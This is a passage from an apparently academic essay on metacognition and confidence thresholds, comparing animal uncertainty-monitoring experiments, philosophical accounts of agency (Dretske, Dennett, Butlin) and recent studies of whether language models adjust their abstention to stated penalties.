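Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, report a consensus that great apes and some macaques monitor and control some of their thinking, and that simple learning by association cannot fully explain their behaviour. They consider it unclear whether capuchin monkeys do the same. In one experiment, six capuchins hardly ever skipped boxes of middling density, though they learned to give a "middle" response to the same boxes when it earned a reward. This is hard to explain by reward learning, since capuchins that can recognise a middling box should also be able to learn that answering "sparse" or "dense" to it is poorly rewarded.

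Response competition is one of several other possible explanations. An animal with no strong inclination towards any answer may take the escape option by default. Experimenters can prevent this by separating the choice of an answer from the choice to escape. Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace showed monkeys six pictures, then nine pictures that included one of the six, and had them touch the one they had seen before. The monkeys then chose between two icons. One gave a large reward if the answer had been right and nothing otherwise, and the other always gave a small reward. The monkeys chose the risky icon more often after right answers than after wrong ones.

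Carruthers and Williams suggest that an animal might be responding to the risk of the situation, or to anxiety, without being aware of its own ignorance. The psychologist Josef Perner similarly distinguishes being uncertain from knowing that one is uncertain. Subias and colleagues think that brain studies can help here. In monkeys with an impaired dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, judgments about memory or perception no longer matched memory or perception itself. The monkeys had the information but behaved as if they did not. This suggests that a separate process assesses memory and perception, but it does not settle whether that process involves awareness.

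Monkeys' confidence can also be mistaken. In *Monkey Judgments of Memory*, Beran and Friedlein describe a study in which monkeys bet more on their memory of pictures that were easier to see, although they remembered those pictures no better. This could be a reaction to the picture alone, but people make similar mistakes about words in different fonts. Subias and colleagues therefore doubt that researchers should rule out metacognition whenever an animal relies on a visible cue.

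### The signal and the cut-off

In this debate, tracing a criterion to reward counts against self-monitoring. In AI, people often take the fact that a threshold came from training as a point in the system's favour, because no engineer typed it in. Dretske's complaint about the thermostat rests on a similar thought. These two lines of argument seem to conflict, but they are about different things. The animal argument is about what the behaviour depends on, which could be an internal signal of confidence or only the features of the question. The AI argument is about what fixed the cut-off. Any combination is possible:

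| Case | What the behaviour depends on | What fixed the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| A dolphin that has only learned to avoid tones near 2,100 hertz | The tone | Reward |
| Hampton's monkeys, if he is right about them | Whether they remember | Reward |
| Version A | The model's confidence | An engineer |
| Version C, if it works as intended | The model's confidence | Reward in training |
| A model that has learned to refuse questions about minor poets | The topic | Training |
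| A filter that blocks questions about minor poets | The topic | An engineer |

The reward objection matters because training on particular tones or boxes can teach an animal to avoid them. A history of reward is therefore a reason for suspicion, but only dependence on the stimulus would count against monitoring. The experimenters' replies fit this reading. Delayed feedback, new tasks and hidden difficulty all make it harder to rely on the stimulus, but none stops reward from influencing the cut-off. Hampton's monkeys were still working for food, and the value of the sure food still determined when it was best to decline.

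Suppose a monkey were born with a tendency to decline tests when its chance of being right fell below 0.6, and reward had never changed that tendency. If it declined because its memory had faded, it would be monitoring its memory as much as Hampton's monkeys were. If it were instead born with an aversion to middling boxes, it would not be monitoring anything, even though reward had not produced the aversion. Carruthers's objection would apply to both monkeys, because it concerns whether the internal signal is about the animal's own mind.

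Goldsmith and Koriat (2003), in *Dolphins on the witness stand*, proposed a way to study an animal's confidence signal separately from the threshold applied to it. They objected that the usual experiments measure monitoring only through the decision to decline, which also depends on the threshold. An animal that never declines might be unable to tell when it is likely to be wrong, or it might be able to tell but not act on it. They suggested developing hesitation and wavering into an independent measure of confidence. Experimenters could then change the reward for accuracy and see whether the threshold moved while confidence stayed the same.

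Some evidence suggests that apes require more certainty before choosing when the reward is better. In one task, an experimenter hides food in one of several tubes, and the ape can bend down and look inside before choosing. Apes looked more often when the food was more attractive, even if they had seen where it went. But Subias and colleagues caution that apes may enjoy looking at good food, and the experiment had no separate measure of confidence.

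Kumaran and colleagues have already made such a separate measurement in language models. They found that GPT-4o's abstentions depended more on its confidence than on the topic, which is the kind of evidence the animal researchers were looking for. Training alone would not have established this. In version A, the wrapper's code shows that the decision depends on the model's confidence, but in version C the engineers have to find out by experiment whether it does.

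## Does it matter whether a threshold was learned or designed?

Suppose the engineers run these experiments and find that version C's abstentions depend only on its confidence, with a cut-off of 0.8. They also have a version A with 0.8 in its wrapper, built on a model with the same knowledge and equally accurate confidence. Both systems answer "Helsinki", decline to give the poet's birthday, and agree on every other question. They still differ in where the comparison happens, so suppose the engineers also move version A's 0.8 from the wrapper into the model by setting some of its parameters by hand, which would be very hard in practice. The system with the typed threshold and the one with the trained threshold now differ only in their history. The philosopher Fred Dretske gave an influential argument that this kind of difference matters.

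### Triggering and structuring causes

Dretske set out his account in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) and returned to it in a 1999 article on machines, plants and animals. It depends on an ambiguity in the question of why something happened. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, give the example of a friend's garage door that opens as the day gets warmer. The heat bent a metal strip in a thermostat, which closed a circuit and started the door's motor. But a visitor who knew all this might still wonder why the thermostat controls the garage door and not the furnace. Perhaps the friend found that opening the door cools the house, or did the wiring as a joke. Dretske calls the rise in temperature the triggering cause of the opening, and whatever led to the wiring its structuring cause.

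The typed and trained systems have the same triggering causes. When someone asks for the poet's birthday, the question produces a confidence of 0.3 in both systems, and both answer "I don't know". The structuring cause is whatever made low confidence lead to that answer instead of a guess. An engineer set up this link in the typed system, and training produced it in the trained one.

Dretske holds that when we explain behaviour by someone's reasons, we are looking for a structuring cause. An ordinary thermostat turns on the furnace because an engineer knew that its strip bends with the temperature and wired the strip to control the furnace. The strip's relation to the temperature helps explain the wiring, but only through what the engineer knew and wanted.

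His contrasting case is a rat in a box where pressing a lever produces food only while a light is on. At first, the rat has internal states that occur when the light is on, but none of them makes it press. After enough rewarded presses, one of them does. That state comes to control the pressing because it occurs when the light is on, and nobody has to know that it exists. Dretske concludes that the state now means that the light is on, and that this meaning helps explain why the rat presses.

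For Dretske, a state *indicates* a condition if the condition reliably holds when the state occurs, as a wide fifth ring in a tree trunk indicates that the tree grew well in its fifth year. The state *represents* the condition only once it has acquired the function of indicating it. Error is then possible, because the state can fail to perform its function. The rat's state acquires this function through learning. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, gives the strict definition, under which a state indicates a condition only if the condition is certain to hold when the state occurs. By that standard, a confidence of 0.3 cannot indicate a mistake, since 30 percent of such answers are right, but it could indicate that the answer is risky.

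With that adjustment, the trained system resembles the rat. Training linked low confidence to abstaining only because low confidence went with mistakes, which lost points. The typed system would abstain at low confidence even if its confidence did not predict mistakes, provided the engineer typed in the 0.8 without checking.

This contrast is weaker when the engineer checks how confidence relates to mistakes. The quiz engineers marked 1,000 held-out answers and moved the cut-off from 0.80 to 0.90 because answers just below 0.90 were right only 70 percent of the time. That relation therefore helped cause their threshold, as it did in the trained system, although it worked through the engineers' beliefs. In Cao and colleagues' harness, a standard fitting method drew the boundary, so nobody needed a belief about where it should go. Dretske therefore needs a reason why the engineers' involvement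 should make a difference.

Dretske's account also has limits as a theory of reasons. Ludwig points out that a belief has no fixed effect on behaviour. If I believe that you have insulted me, I may return the insult, plan revenge or do nothing, depending on what else I believe and want. An account that ties each state to one learned movement leaves out most of this. Lockery and Stich similarly conclude that Dretske's notion is useful for animal psychology but a poor model of human thought. The trained system's abstention is simple enough for his account to cover, but the account would fit less well if the same low confidence led a model to abstain, warn the user or look something up, depending on its other information.

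Dretske also compares a thermostat turning on a furnace to a duke who stands up because the queen has entered. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* objects that the two cases involve different kinds of "because". The Dutch word *aangezien* ("because") suits the duke but not the thermostat, since it suggests someone considering what to do. Dutch usage is weak evidence about the nature of reasons, but a duke can think about whether to stand. Neither quiz system considers whether to abstain, and training a system to abstain would not by itself give it that ability.

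### Could evolution or a designer do the same work?

Dennett (1991) criticised Dretske's emphasis on learning in *Ways of Establishing Harmony*. Butlin (2022) summarises the objection in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, saying it is unclear why the relation between the environment, an internal state and behaviour must come from learning, when it could also come from evolution or design.

Dennett had already argued in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that if trial and error in one animal's life can give a state its meaning, trial and error over the life of a species should be able to do so as well. A newly hatched cuckoo, for example, looks around the nest for other eggs and tries to roll them over the edge. It presumably has no idea why, but its behaviour has a point, since the other eggs are potential rivals for food. Dretske accepted that his own view rules out innate beliefs. He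 told Dennett in correspondence that beliefs and desires explain only patterns of behaviour that an organism acquires during its life.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor found another difficulty in drawing a line between learning and its result. On Dretske's account, a state cannot be in error until learning has given it a meaning, so there has to be a moment when learning ends. Fodor asked what marks that moment. For animals, any such moment seems arbitrary. Language models are unusual because developers often stop adjusting a model's parameters before they release it.

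In the same book, Dennett tries to show that human purposes are as second-hand as a machine's. He imagines a coin detector in an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. Someone moves it to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same size, weight and metal. Nothing inside the detector has changed, but accepting an American quarter now counts as a mistake, because its new owners use it to detect balboas. Similarly, if the quiz organisers raise the penalty to 10, answering at a confidence of 0.85 becomes a mistake for the typed and trained systems alike.

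Most people would agree that the coin detector has no purposes except its owners'. Dennett then asks the reader to imagine hibernating in a capsule until 2401. To protect the capsule, you build a robot around it that can find energy, avoid danger and make plans while you sleep. The robot might form alliances with other robots, or adopt projects that harm you. Someone who thinks that artefacts have only borrowed purposes must say that all the robot's purposes are yours. But Dennett, following the biologist Richard Dawkins, compares people to the robot and their genes to the sleeper. Natural selection shaped us as machines for preserving genes, although we can ignore that goal and choose others. If the robot's purposes are not its own because of where they came from, then our purposes are not our own either.

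The comparison works against anyone who thinks that having a designer rules out having purposes of one's own. But the sleeper wants something and genes do not, as Dennett himself stresses, so it is odd to say that we borrowed our purposes from them. The comparison is also weaker against Dretske than against other critics of machines, because Dretske did not think that being an artefact settled the matter. He replied that the robot would probably acquire meanings of its own during its first days or years of service, though he thought no artefact could have them at the moment of its creation. (Butlin notes with surprise that in 1993 Dretske called genuine artificial intelligence impossible, on the ground that nothing artificial is a product of learning.) By this reasoning, a system that learned its threshold could have meanings of its own that a system with a typed-in threshold lacks, but Dennett's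 question about why learning should be special remains open.

### Independence from the designer's knowledge

One reply is that without the learning requirement, thermostats and plants would count as agents. Dretske's plant example is the scarlet gilia, whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, so something inside it must track the season and cause the change. Few people want to call this action. Butlin finds the reply unsatisfying, presumably because we can want these verdicts without knowing why learning should make the difference.

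A better reply draws on Russell and Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook, where a system is autonomous to the extent that it does not depend on its designers' knowledge. Butlin extends this to any information that went into a thing's initial form. The cuckoo's behaviour reflects what worked for its ancestors, and the thermostat's reflects what an engineer knew, but the rat's pressing reflects what the rat itself encountered. On this view, learning can make a system autonomous in a way that evolution and design cannot.

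When the quiz system's model reported 0.85 confidence, it was right only 70 percent of the time, and the engineers had to discover this and correct for it. Training under the quiz payoffs would push the model to abstain on such answers whether or not anyone had noticed the problem. The trained system depends less on its makers' knowledge in this respect, but the engineers still chose the questions, the penalty and the grader, and any mistakes the grader made would affect what the system learned. Autonomy in this sense is a matter of degree. It concerns how the system got its threshold, so it does not show that the system with the typed-in threshold is any less in control of a given answer. Butlin grants the learning requirement for the sake of argument and doesn't claim that autonomy fully justifies it.

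Bennett's *Folk-Psychological Explanations* gives evolution, design and learning more equal roles. Bennett thinks we may explain an animal's behaviour by a goal, such as catching rabbits, only if the animal has many ways of pursuing that goal and it is not a coincidence that one animal has them all. If it were a coincidence, seeing the animal catch rabbits in some ways would give us no reason to expect it to catch them in others. Evolution can rule out coincidence, as can a designer who built all the mechanisms for that purpose. Bennett imagines "frozen" animals that inherit a rich set of hunting methods and never modify them. He thinks such animals are very unlikely to evolve, but if they did, we could explain their hunting by its goal. He also holds that an ability to learn is enough without evolution or design. If a freak mutation gave an animal a new goal and it could learn from experience,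 we could predict that it would find new ways to pursue that goal.

Bennett rules out the thermostat on different grounds. Its switch closes when it cools to 66 degrees Fahrenheit and opens when it warms to 70. This covers everything we might describe as its trying to keep the room near 68, so the goal adds nothing to the explanation. By the same test, if "say 'I don't know' when confidence is below 0.8" covers everything a system with a typed-in threshold does, it also covers everything a system that learned the same threshold does, and neither has a goal that we need to explain its answers. A system would do better on this test if many unlike signs of trouble, such as an unfamiliar name or two dates that don't fit together, led it to abstain through different mechanisms. Training on varied questions seems more likely to produce that than an engineer typing in a number. But Bennett's test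 would apply to what the system contains now, whatever produced it.

### Learning from the later effects of an output

Butlin accepts Dretske's requirement of learning but argues that it is too easy to meet. AlexNet, a program from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. In training, it gives each category a probability for a picture, and an algorithm then adjusts its parameters to make the correct label more probable. Eventually a pattern of activity that correlates with pandas produces the label "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions for acting. Butlin finds it implausible that AlexNet is an agent, since it has a function, as a heart does, but pursues no goal.

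He compares it with DQN, a 2015 system that learned to play Atari video games by reinforcement learning, with the score as its reward. AlexNet was trained on correct labels, which is called supervised learning, whereas DQN was not given the correct moves. DQN's moves also change what appears on the screen next, while AlexNet's label for one picture has no effect on the next picture. DQN may have to make a move that scores nothing to reach a position where it can score later, and its learning method allows for this.

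Butlin proposes that an agent must choose some outputs as a result of learning, and that this learning must be sensitive to *instrumental* value, meaning the value an output has because of what it makes possible. On this view, a robot that follows a typed-in route through a maze is not an agent, because it produces useful steps without learning. AlexNet is not an agent either, because although it learns, its outputs make nothing further possible during training.

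The requirement concerns a system's past learning. Engineers often stop a system's learning and run it with fixed parameters, and Butlin holds that such a system is still an agent because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning. Now suppose that engineers record DQN's moves and use supervised learning to train another network to copy them. This mimic would behave like DQN, but Butlin denies that it is an agent. The moves' later effects explain why DQN made them, and therefore what is in the recordings, but the mimic's own learning was not sensitive to those effects.

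One could object that we should look at what a system does just before it acts, such as any reasoning about its options, rather than at its distant past. Butlin replies that this would make it hard to tell AlexNet from DQN, since neither reasons much before producing an output. This reply works only if we want to tell them apart, and someone who regards both as sophisticated thermostats has no need to.

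### Which learned thresholds would count?

Butlin does not discuss confidence thresholds, so applying his view to them takes some interpretation. Training the quiz system on target replies is supervised learning, so the system would be like AlexNet.

Rewarding single answers is reinforcement learning, but it resembles a bandit problem, which Butlin excludes. In a bandit problem, a gambler learns which of several slot machines pays best. The gambler's choices don't change the machines, so there are no later effects to exploit. Quiz questions vary, but the answer to one doesn't affect which comes next. If the trained system learned its 0.8 threshold this way, Butlin would probably not regard it as any more of an agent than the system whose designers typed the threshold in.

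The best choice can change if the system can look something up before deciding. Suppose that doing so takes 0.1 points off its score, that right and wrong answers still score 1 and −4, and that the system is 0.7 confident in an answer. Answering at once scores 5 × 0.7 − 4 = −0.5 on average, and abstaining scores 0. Suppose looking it up raises the system's confidence to 0.95 two thirds of the time and lowers it to 0.2 the rest of the time. At 0.95 it should answer, for an average of 0.75 points, and at 0.2 it should abstain. Looking it up first therefore scores ⅔ × 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.4 points on average.

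A system that learned only from the immediate reward would never look anything up, because the immediate effect is always a loss of 0.1. DQN's method, called Q-learning, gets around this. It keeps an estimate *Q* of the total reward to expect from each action in each situation, and after each action it moves the estimate in the direction of

*R* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *R* is the immediate reward, *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the old estimate for the action just taken, and *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimate for the best action in the resulting situation. The factor *γ* can make later rewards count for less, but here it is 1. In this example, the system has learned that answering at 0.95 is worth 0.75, and its estimate for looking things up at 0.7 is still 0. If it looks something up and reaches 0.95, the formula gives −0.1 + 0.75 − 0 = 0.65, so the estimate rises. Sometimes its confidence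 will fall to 0.2 instead, which lowers the estimate, and over many questions the estimate settles near 0.4. The system then looks things up because of what this allows it to do next, so looking things up has instrumental value in Butlin's sense.

The best policy also has new cut-offs. If looking something up always changes the system's confidence to 0.95 or 0.2, then from a starting confidence of *p* the chance of reaching 0.95 must be (*p* − 0.2)/0.75 for the confidence to be accurate. Looking it up is then worth *p* − 0.3, which is better than abstaining when *p* is above 0.3. Answering at once is worth 5*p* − 4, which is better still when *p* is above 0.925. So the system should abstain below 0.3, look things up between 0.3 and 0.925, and answer at once above that, applying the old threshold of 0.8 only after it has looked.

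| How the quiz system got its policy | Dretske's conditions | Butlin's view |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer typed in 0.8 | Not met | Not an agent |
| Training on target replies | Met | Not an agent |
| Reward for single short answers | Met | Probably not an agent |
| Reward over several steps, with looking up | Met | An agent |
| Supervised training to copy the policy learned over several steps | Met | Not an agent |
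| Calculating the best policy from odds supplied by engineers | Not met | Not an agent |

The last row describes what reinforcement learning researchers call planning. A planner takes later effects into account, but Butlin excludes it because it does not learn. Watson may be an example, since it simulated the rest of the game to set its threshold in *Jeopardy!* endgames. Whether it counts as a mere planner depends on how much of its model of the game came from its engineers and how much from learning.

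Language models complicate the third row. Butlin says that models trained only to predict the next word are not agents, because in training their outputs never affect their later inputs. But when a model writes a reply, each word becomes part of the input for the next. If developers reward whole replies, a model could learn to check a date early in a reply because replies with such checks tend to end in better answers. Butlin allows that a learning method can be sensitive to instrumental value without predicting what each action leads to, for example by averaging the total reward that followed each action. So a model that reasons at length before deciding whether to answer might qualify, even though it gets only one reward per question. A model that replies "Helsinki" or "I don't know" without reasoning first has little opportunity to learn which earlier steps lead to better answers.

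The monkey Murph is more like the system that looks things up than his simple choices suggest. Skipping a hard trial earned him no food, but it let him reach the next trial without risking a timeout. Unless he found timeouts unpleasant in themselves, learning to skip required some sensitivity to later reward.

Butlin's theory is about minimal agency, which distinguishes things that act from things that don't. If a system does not act, its abstentions can hardly be its own acts of control. But the theory does not imply that every threshold in an agent is the agent's own. For example, a system that learned over many steps to play video games would still be an agent if an engineer then set its confidence threshold to 0.8.

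### A threshold set at one remove

A sceptic may think the engineers also set the trained system's threshold, since they indirectly chose 0.8 by choosing a penalty of 4, and training only calculated the result.

The sceptic is largely right about the threshold's numerical value in the case of single answers. But an external reward does not always make control someone else's. Koriat and Goldsmith set the penalties their students faced, yet the students still controlled their own answers. An engineer who sets a penalty also does not specify which internal state should lead to abstention. In Dretske's terms, she chooses what to reward, and training makes a state that correlates with mistakes control whether the system answers.

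When a task takes several steps, the reward alone no longer determines the thresholds. The thresholds of 0.3 and 0.925 also depended on how informative a lookup was. If a good result raised the system's confidence only to 0.9, the best thresholds under the same rewards would be 0.34 and about 0.88. The engineer need not know how good the source of information is, and if it got worse, further training would move the thresholds even if the reward stayed the same. She could have calculated them if she had known how good the source was, but the same is true of much of what a rat learns in a box she built.

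The sceptic can still object that the engineer intends a particular result. An engineer who chooses a penalty of 4 because she wants a cut-off of 0.8 has a goal in mind, which evolution never does. In this respect she resembles someone who deliberately shapes another person's preferences. This objection is about whose purposes the system serves, and it applies whether she typed in the threshold or spent a year training the system to learn it.

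### Swampman

Views that depend on a system's history also have to deal with swampman, a hypothetical perfect replica of an adult human that emerges by chance from a swamp. It would behave like the person it resembles, but it would have learned nothing. Butlin accepts that it would not immediately be an agent. Ludwig uses a similar case against Dretske. If you became convinced that someone, perhaps yourself, had existed for only five minutes, you would still explain that person's actions by citing reasons. On Dretske's account you could not, because there would be no learning to refer to.

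Besides appealing to this intuition, Ludwig argues that on Dretske's account a state gets its meaning by coming to control behaviour, so the meaning cannot explain why the state came to have that control. In the trained system, low confidence leads to abstention because it went with mistakes during training. The fact that it came to mean "probably wrong" adds nothing to this explanation. A defender of Dretske could reply that citing the meaning is an indirect way of citing the relation that does explain the control, but Ludwig finds this implausible because we could then cite that relation directly. If Ludwig is right, training explains how the link between confidence and abstention arose, much as the engineer's decision explains the same link in the typed system, and Dretske has not shown that only training allows a meaning to explain behaviour.

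A software version of swampman would be a blank memory chip that random faults happened to fill with exactly the trained system's parameters. An ordinary copy, by contrast, has those parameters because of the training. The chance copy would abstain on the same questions as the original, so testing them on new questions would not tell them apart. If the original is an agent on Butlin's theory, the chance copy is not. That is hard to accept if we are asking whether a system now controls its own answering, because both systems go through the same process between receiving a question and answering it. Dennett defines control by what one thing can make another do, without mentioning the past.

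A system's history may still be needed to say when its threshold is wrong, though the use people make of the system can also set a standard. If the trained system had ended up with a cut-off of 0.6, it would have fallen short of what its training rewarded. The chance copy has no history that would make 0.6 a mistake. Butlin relies on this idea when he derives an agent's goals from its learning. But the owners in Panama gave the coin detector a new standard by putting it to a new use, and entering the chance copy in the quiz would give it a standard in the same way. A cut-off of 0.6 would then be too low, because answers given at confidences between 0.6 and 0.8 lose points on average.

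## Is the control a system's own if it can change the threshold?

Neither a typed threshold nor a trained one changes once the system is in use, even if the quiz organisers raise the penalty. Version D resets its threshold while it runs, so it can correct a bad one without waiting for an engineer. This may give it a better claim to control its own answering, whatever its history. Ji and colleagues draw a related distinction between self-control, which changes the output a system is producing now, and self-adaptation, which carries the consequences into its later behaviour. Version A has at most self-control.

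Systems that change their own thresholds differ a great deal, however:

| How the threshold changes | Example from the quiz | What comes from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | The cut-off stays at 0.8 | The number |
| A formula recalculates it from the stated penalty | A penalty of 10 gives 0.91 | The formula and the payoffs |
| A rule adjusts it after each result | The cut-off rises after a mistake and falls after a right answer | The target error rate and the size of each adjustment |
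| The system chooses what to aim for | It learns that a hospital uses its answers and decides to allow one mistake in 100 | Whatever makes it prefer that target |

Recalculating the threshold as *L*/(1 + *L*) takes one line of code and adjusts to a new penalty at once. But it assumes the model's confidence is accurate, so an overconfident model will still answer too often. A system has to learn from its results to correct for this.

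### A threshold that learns from mistakes

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) gives a simple rule for learning from results, for systems that predict a range instead of a single answer, such as "between 1821 and 1829" for the poet's year of birth. The system scores how badly each possible answer fits its prediction, and the range includes every answer that scores at or below a cut-off. Ordinary conformal inference sets the cut-off from past cases. If the user accepts an error rate of 10 percent, the cut-off is the score that 90 percent of the right answers in those cases did not exceed. This works as long as new cases resemble the old ones.

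To cope with a changing world, Gibbs and Candès replace the 10 percent in this calculation with a working value, α*ₜ*, which they update after every prediction:

α*ₜ*₊₁ = α*ₜ* + γ(α − err*ₜ*)

Here α is the user's target error rate, err*ₜ* is 1 if the range missed the right answer and 0 if it included it, and γ is the step size. Gibbs and Candès used a target of 0.1 and a step size of 0.005. Starting from a working value of 0.1, a miss gives

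0.1 + 0.005 × (0.1 − 1) = 0.0955

The cut-off now covers 90.45 percent of past right answers, so the next range will be slightly wider. In a test that kept the last 1,250 scores, this would move the cut-off from the 1,125th smallest score to the 1,131st. If the range had included the right answer, the working value would have risen to 0.1005 and the next range would have been slightly narrower. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the working value stays steady when the system misses one time in ten.

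The rule reaches its target in the long run whatever the data are like. If the working value drops below 0, the range includes every possible answer, so the system cannot miss and the value rises. If it goes above 1, the range is empty, so the system must miss and the value falls. Because the working value cannot move far outside 0 to 1, the misses must average out to the target. With these settings, the error rate after 10,000 predictions must lie between 8.2 and 11.8 percent. The guarantee doesn't make the ranges useful, since a system that listed every possible answer nine times out of ten and nothing the tenth time would also meet the target.

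Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on the volatility of share prices and show results for four stocks, including the American mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With a fixed setting, the share of ranges that included the true value strayed far from 90 percent, while the adaptive rule kept it close. They chose these four out of twelve because the fixed method clearly failed on them, but they report that the adaptive rule did well on all twelve.

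Suppose the quiz engineers give version D a similar rule, which raises the threshold by 0.0045 after a mistake and lowers it by 0.0005 after a right answer. If the model is overconfident about a new type of question, the extra mistakes will push the threshold up. But the rule does nothing when the organisers raise the penalty, because the penalty doesn't affect how often the model makes mistakes. Keeping to the target error rate can even lose points. If the questions become so easy that the model is 0.99 confident of most of them and 0.5 confident of the rest, it makes too few mistakes to keep the threshold up, and the threshold falls until the system answers the doubtful questions too. Each of those answers loses 1.5 points on average under the original penalty of 4.

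The user doesn't need to know which threshold to use, but still decides how many mistakes are acceptable. Gibbs and Candès also set the step size by hand, choosing 0.005 because it kept the working value fairly stable while letting it adapt.

### Language models and changed stakes

A language model could in principle recalculate its threshold without anyone writing the formula. If its prompt raised the penalty for a mistake from 4 points to 10, a model that understood the change would answer fewer questions. Several recent studies have tested this by varying the penalty in the prompt.

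Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested ten models, giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining, and a penalty of 0.1 to 100 points for a mistake. On 128 very hard questions from a test called Humanity's Last Exam, the models answered almost everything at every penalty, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain made almost no difference. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, similarly found that 11 leading models typically abstained on fewer than 1 percent of questions at penalties from 1 to 100.

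Some of these answers made sense given the models' overconfidence. Qwen3-Next-Think, one of the models Wang and colleagues tested, reported an average confidence of 0.935, and a model that confident should answer at a penalty of 10, where the best threshold is 0.91. Overconfidence does not explain the choices of OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, which reported 0.51 on average. At penalties of 10 or more, its choices matched the best policy for its own stated confidence only 19 percent of the time. When the researchers applied the payoff formula to that confidence themselves, its average score rose from −0.688 to −0.004, on a scale where abstaining scores 0 and answering everything wrongly scores close to −1.

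The models may be failing at the arithmetic, at combining it with the question, or at using the option to abstain. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested the arithmetic separately in six models from 2024. In the most extreme condition, a right answer earned nothing, a mistake lost a point and refusing lost nothing, so refusing was always the best choice. The models refused only 6 to 42 percent of graduate-level science questions. When the paper presented the same payoffs as a gamble with no question to answer, they refused 93 to 99 percent of the time. The models could evidently work out the gamble but did not apply the result while answering a question.

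Wu and colleagues then split the task into three prompts, for answering, estimating confidence and choosing whether to answer. With a penalty of 8, this raised the average score on the science questions from −3.47 to −1.31, still lower than the score for refusing them all. When the penalty was small, splitting the task lowered scores slightly. The three-prompt sequence resembles Cao and colleagues' harness in that the designers decided when the model should consult its confidence.

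A model might also abstain more because the prompt mentions abstaining, regardless of the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 versions of small open models, taken from successive stages of post-training. The prompts included a threshold, as Kalai and colleagues recommend. At a threshold of 0.75, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 points, when it should have increased it. Without the line, the higher threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points. One model treated up to 40 percent of the questions inconsistently, for example by declining a question at a low threshold and answering it at a higher one.

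Moon also told the models the probability that an answer was right and asked whether to give it at a stated threshold, so the task required no self-knowledge. On a measure where following the rule exactly scores 1 and ignoring it scores 0, the models averaged 0.037. They were not comparing the two numbers in the prompt, so better knowledge of their own accuracy would not have helped.

Other models do respond. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, larger models abstained more as the instructed threshold rose. Servajean and Servajean (2026) found in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* that stated risks also shifted the criterion of GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium. The models chose between two answers, such as whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and the prompt described one answer as high-risk. Each measurement used at least 10,000 sentences. GPT-5's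 criterion moved away from whichever answer was risky, to beyond 0.6 in either direction, where 0 means no preference. Suppose a model with no preference gets 84 percent of both types of sentence right. With a criterion of 0.6, it would wrongly give the risky answer about 5 percent of the time instead of 16, but it would miss about 34 percent of the sentences for which the risky answer was right. The other two models mostly shifted in the right direction too, though not in every task.

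Nobody told these models how far to shift, so in that respect GPT-5's adjustment was more its own than following a stated number would have been. But GPT-5 could favour the safer answer while still answering every question. Abstaining may be harder for models whose training rewarded answers, which would explain why abstention barely changed in the other studies. Nobody has yet tested this by giving the same models the same risks with and without an option to abstain.

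Irrelevant details of the prompt can also move a criterion. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. Raising the stated share of AI texts from 20 to 80 percent moved the criterion in 48 of 72 comparisons, always in the right direction, and the average move across all 72 was 1.19. Changing the order of the two answer options moved the criterion by 0.78 on average, although the order has no bearing on who wrote the text. A change in the criterion is therefore not enough to show that the model responded to a reason.

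### Training a model to adjust

Mohamadi and colleagues tried to teach the adjustment directly. They rewarded a small model for right answers to mathematics problems and penalised it for mistakes, drawing the penalty at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 and stating it in the prompt. The trained model abstained more at higher penalties, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points. When they trained a separate model for each penalty, the rates varied by 34 points. A model trained on the average penalty of 3.6 did slightly better than the one trained on all five, which suggests that the changing penalty acted partly as noise in training.

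Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a model on thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 and tested it on 0.65 and 0.85. Reinforcement learning gave no consistent improvement, though each run was limited to 504 training questions. They had more success with a separate component that learned to judge the model's answers and released those above the threshold. It answered 30.9 percent of one set of trivia questions, compared with 20.2 percent for a filter based on the model's own confidence, and 14.5 percent of its answers were wrong, compared with 23.0 percent for the filter. On a second set of questions, it did worse than abstaining every time. Moon's threshold, also outside the model, similarly did well on the questions used to correct the model's confidence but less well on a new set.

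Nearly all the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and most are small, so newer and larger ones may adjust better. For the models tested, an engineer who needs a threshold that changes reliably with the stakes does best to put the adjustment in the wrapper. People need less help adjusting, since Koriat and Goldsmith's students responded to a fine after hearing about it once.

### How people's criteria shift

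People's criteria also move when nobody changes the stakes. In *A Theory of Criterion Setting with an Application to Sequential Dependencies*, Michel Treisman and Thomas Williams (1984) tried to explain why a person's answer on one trial depends on earlier trials. In a hearing test, for example, someone who has just reported a faint tone may be more likely to report another, even if the experimenter presents the tones at random.

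In their theory, a person starts with a criterion based on what she knows about the task, such as how often tones occur and what mistakes cost. Each trial then adds small adjustments, which fade over the following trials. One process, tracking, makes the latest answer easier to repeat, because things in the world tend to persist. If you have just heard an animal in the bushes, it is probably still there. Another process, stabilisation, moves the criterion towards the average of recent sensations. This stops it from becoming so high or so low that the person gives the same answer every time.

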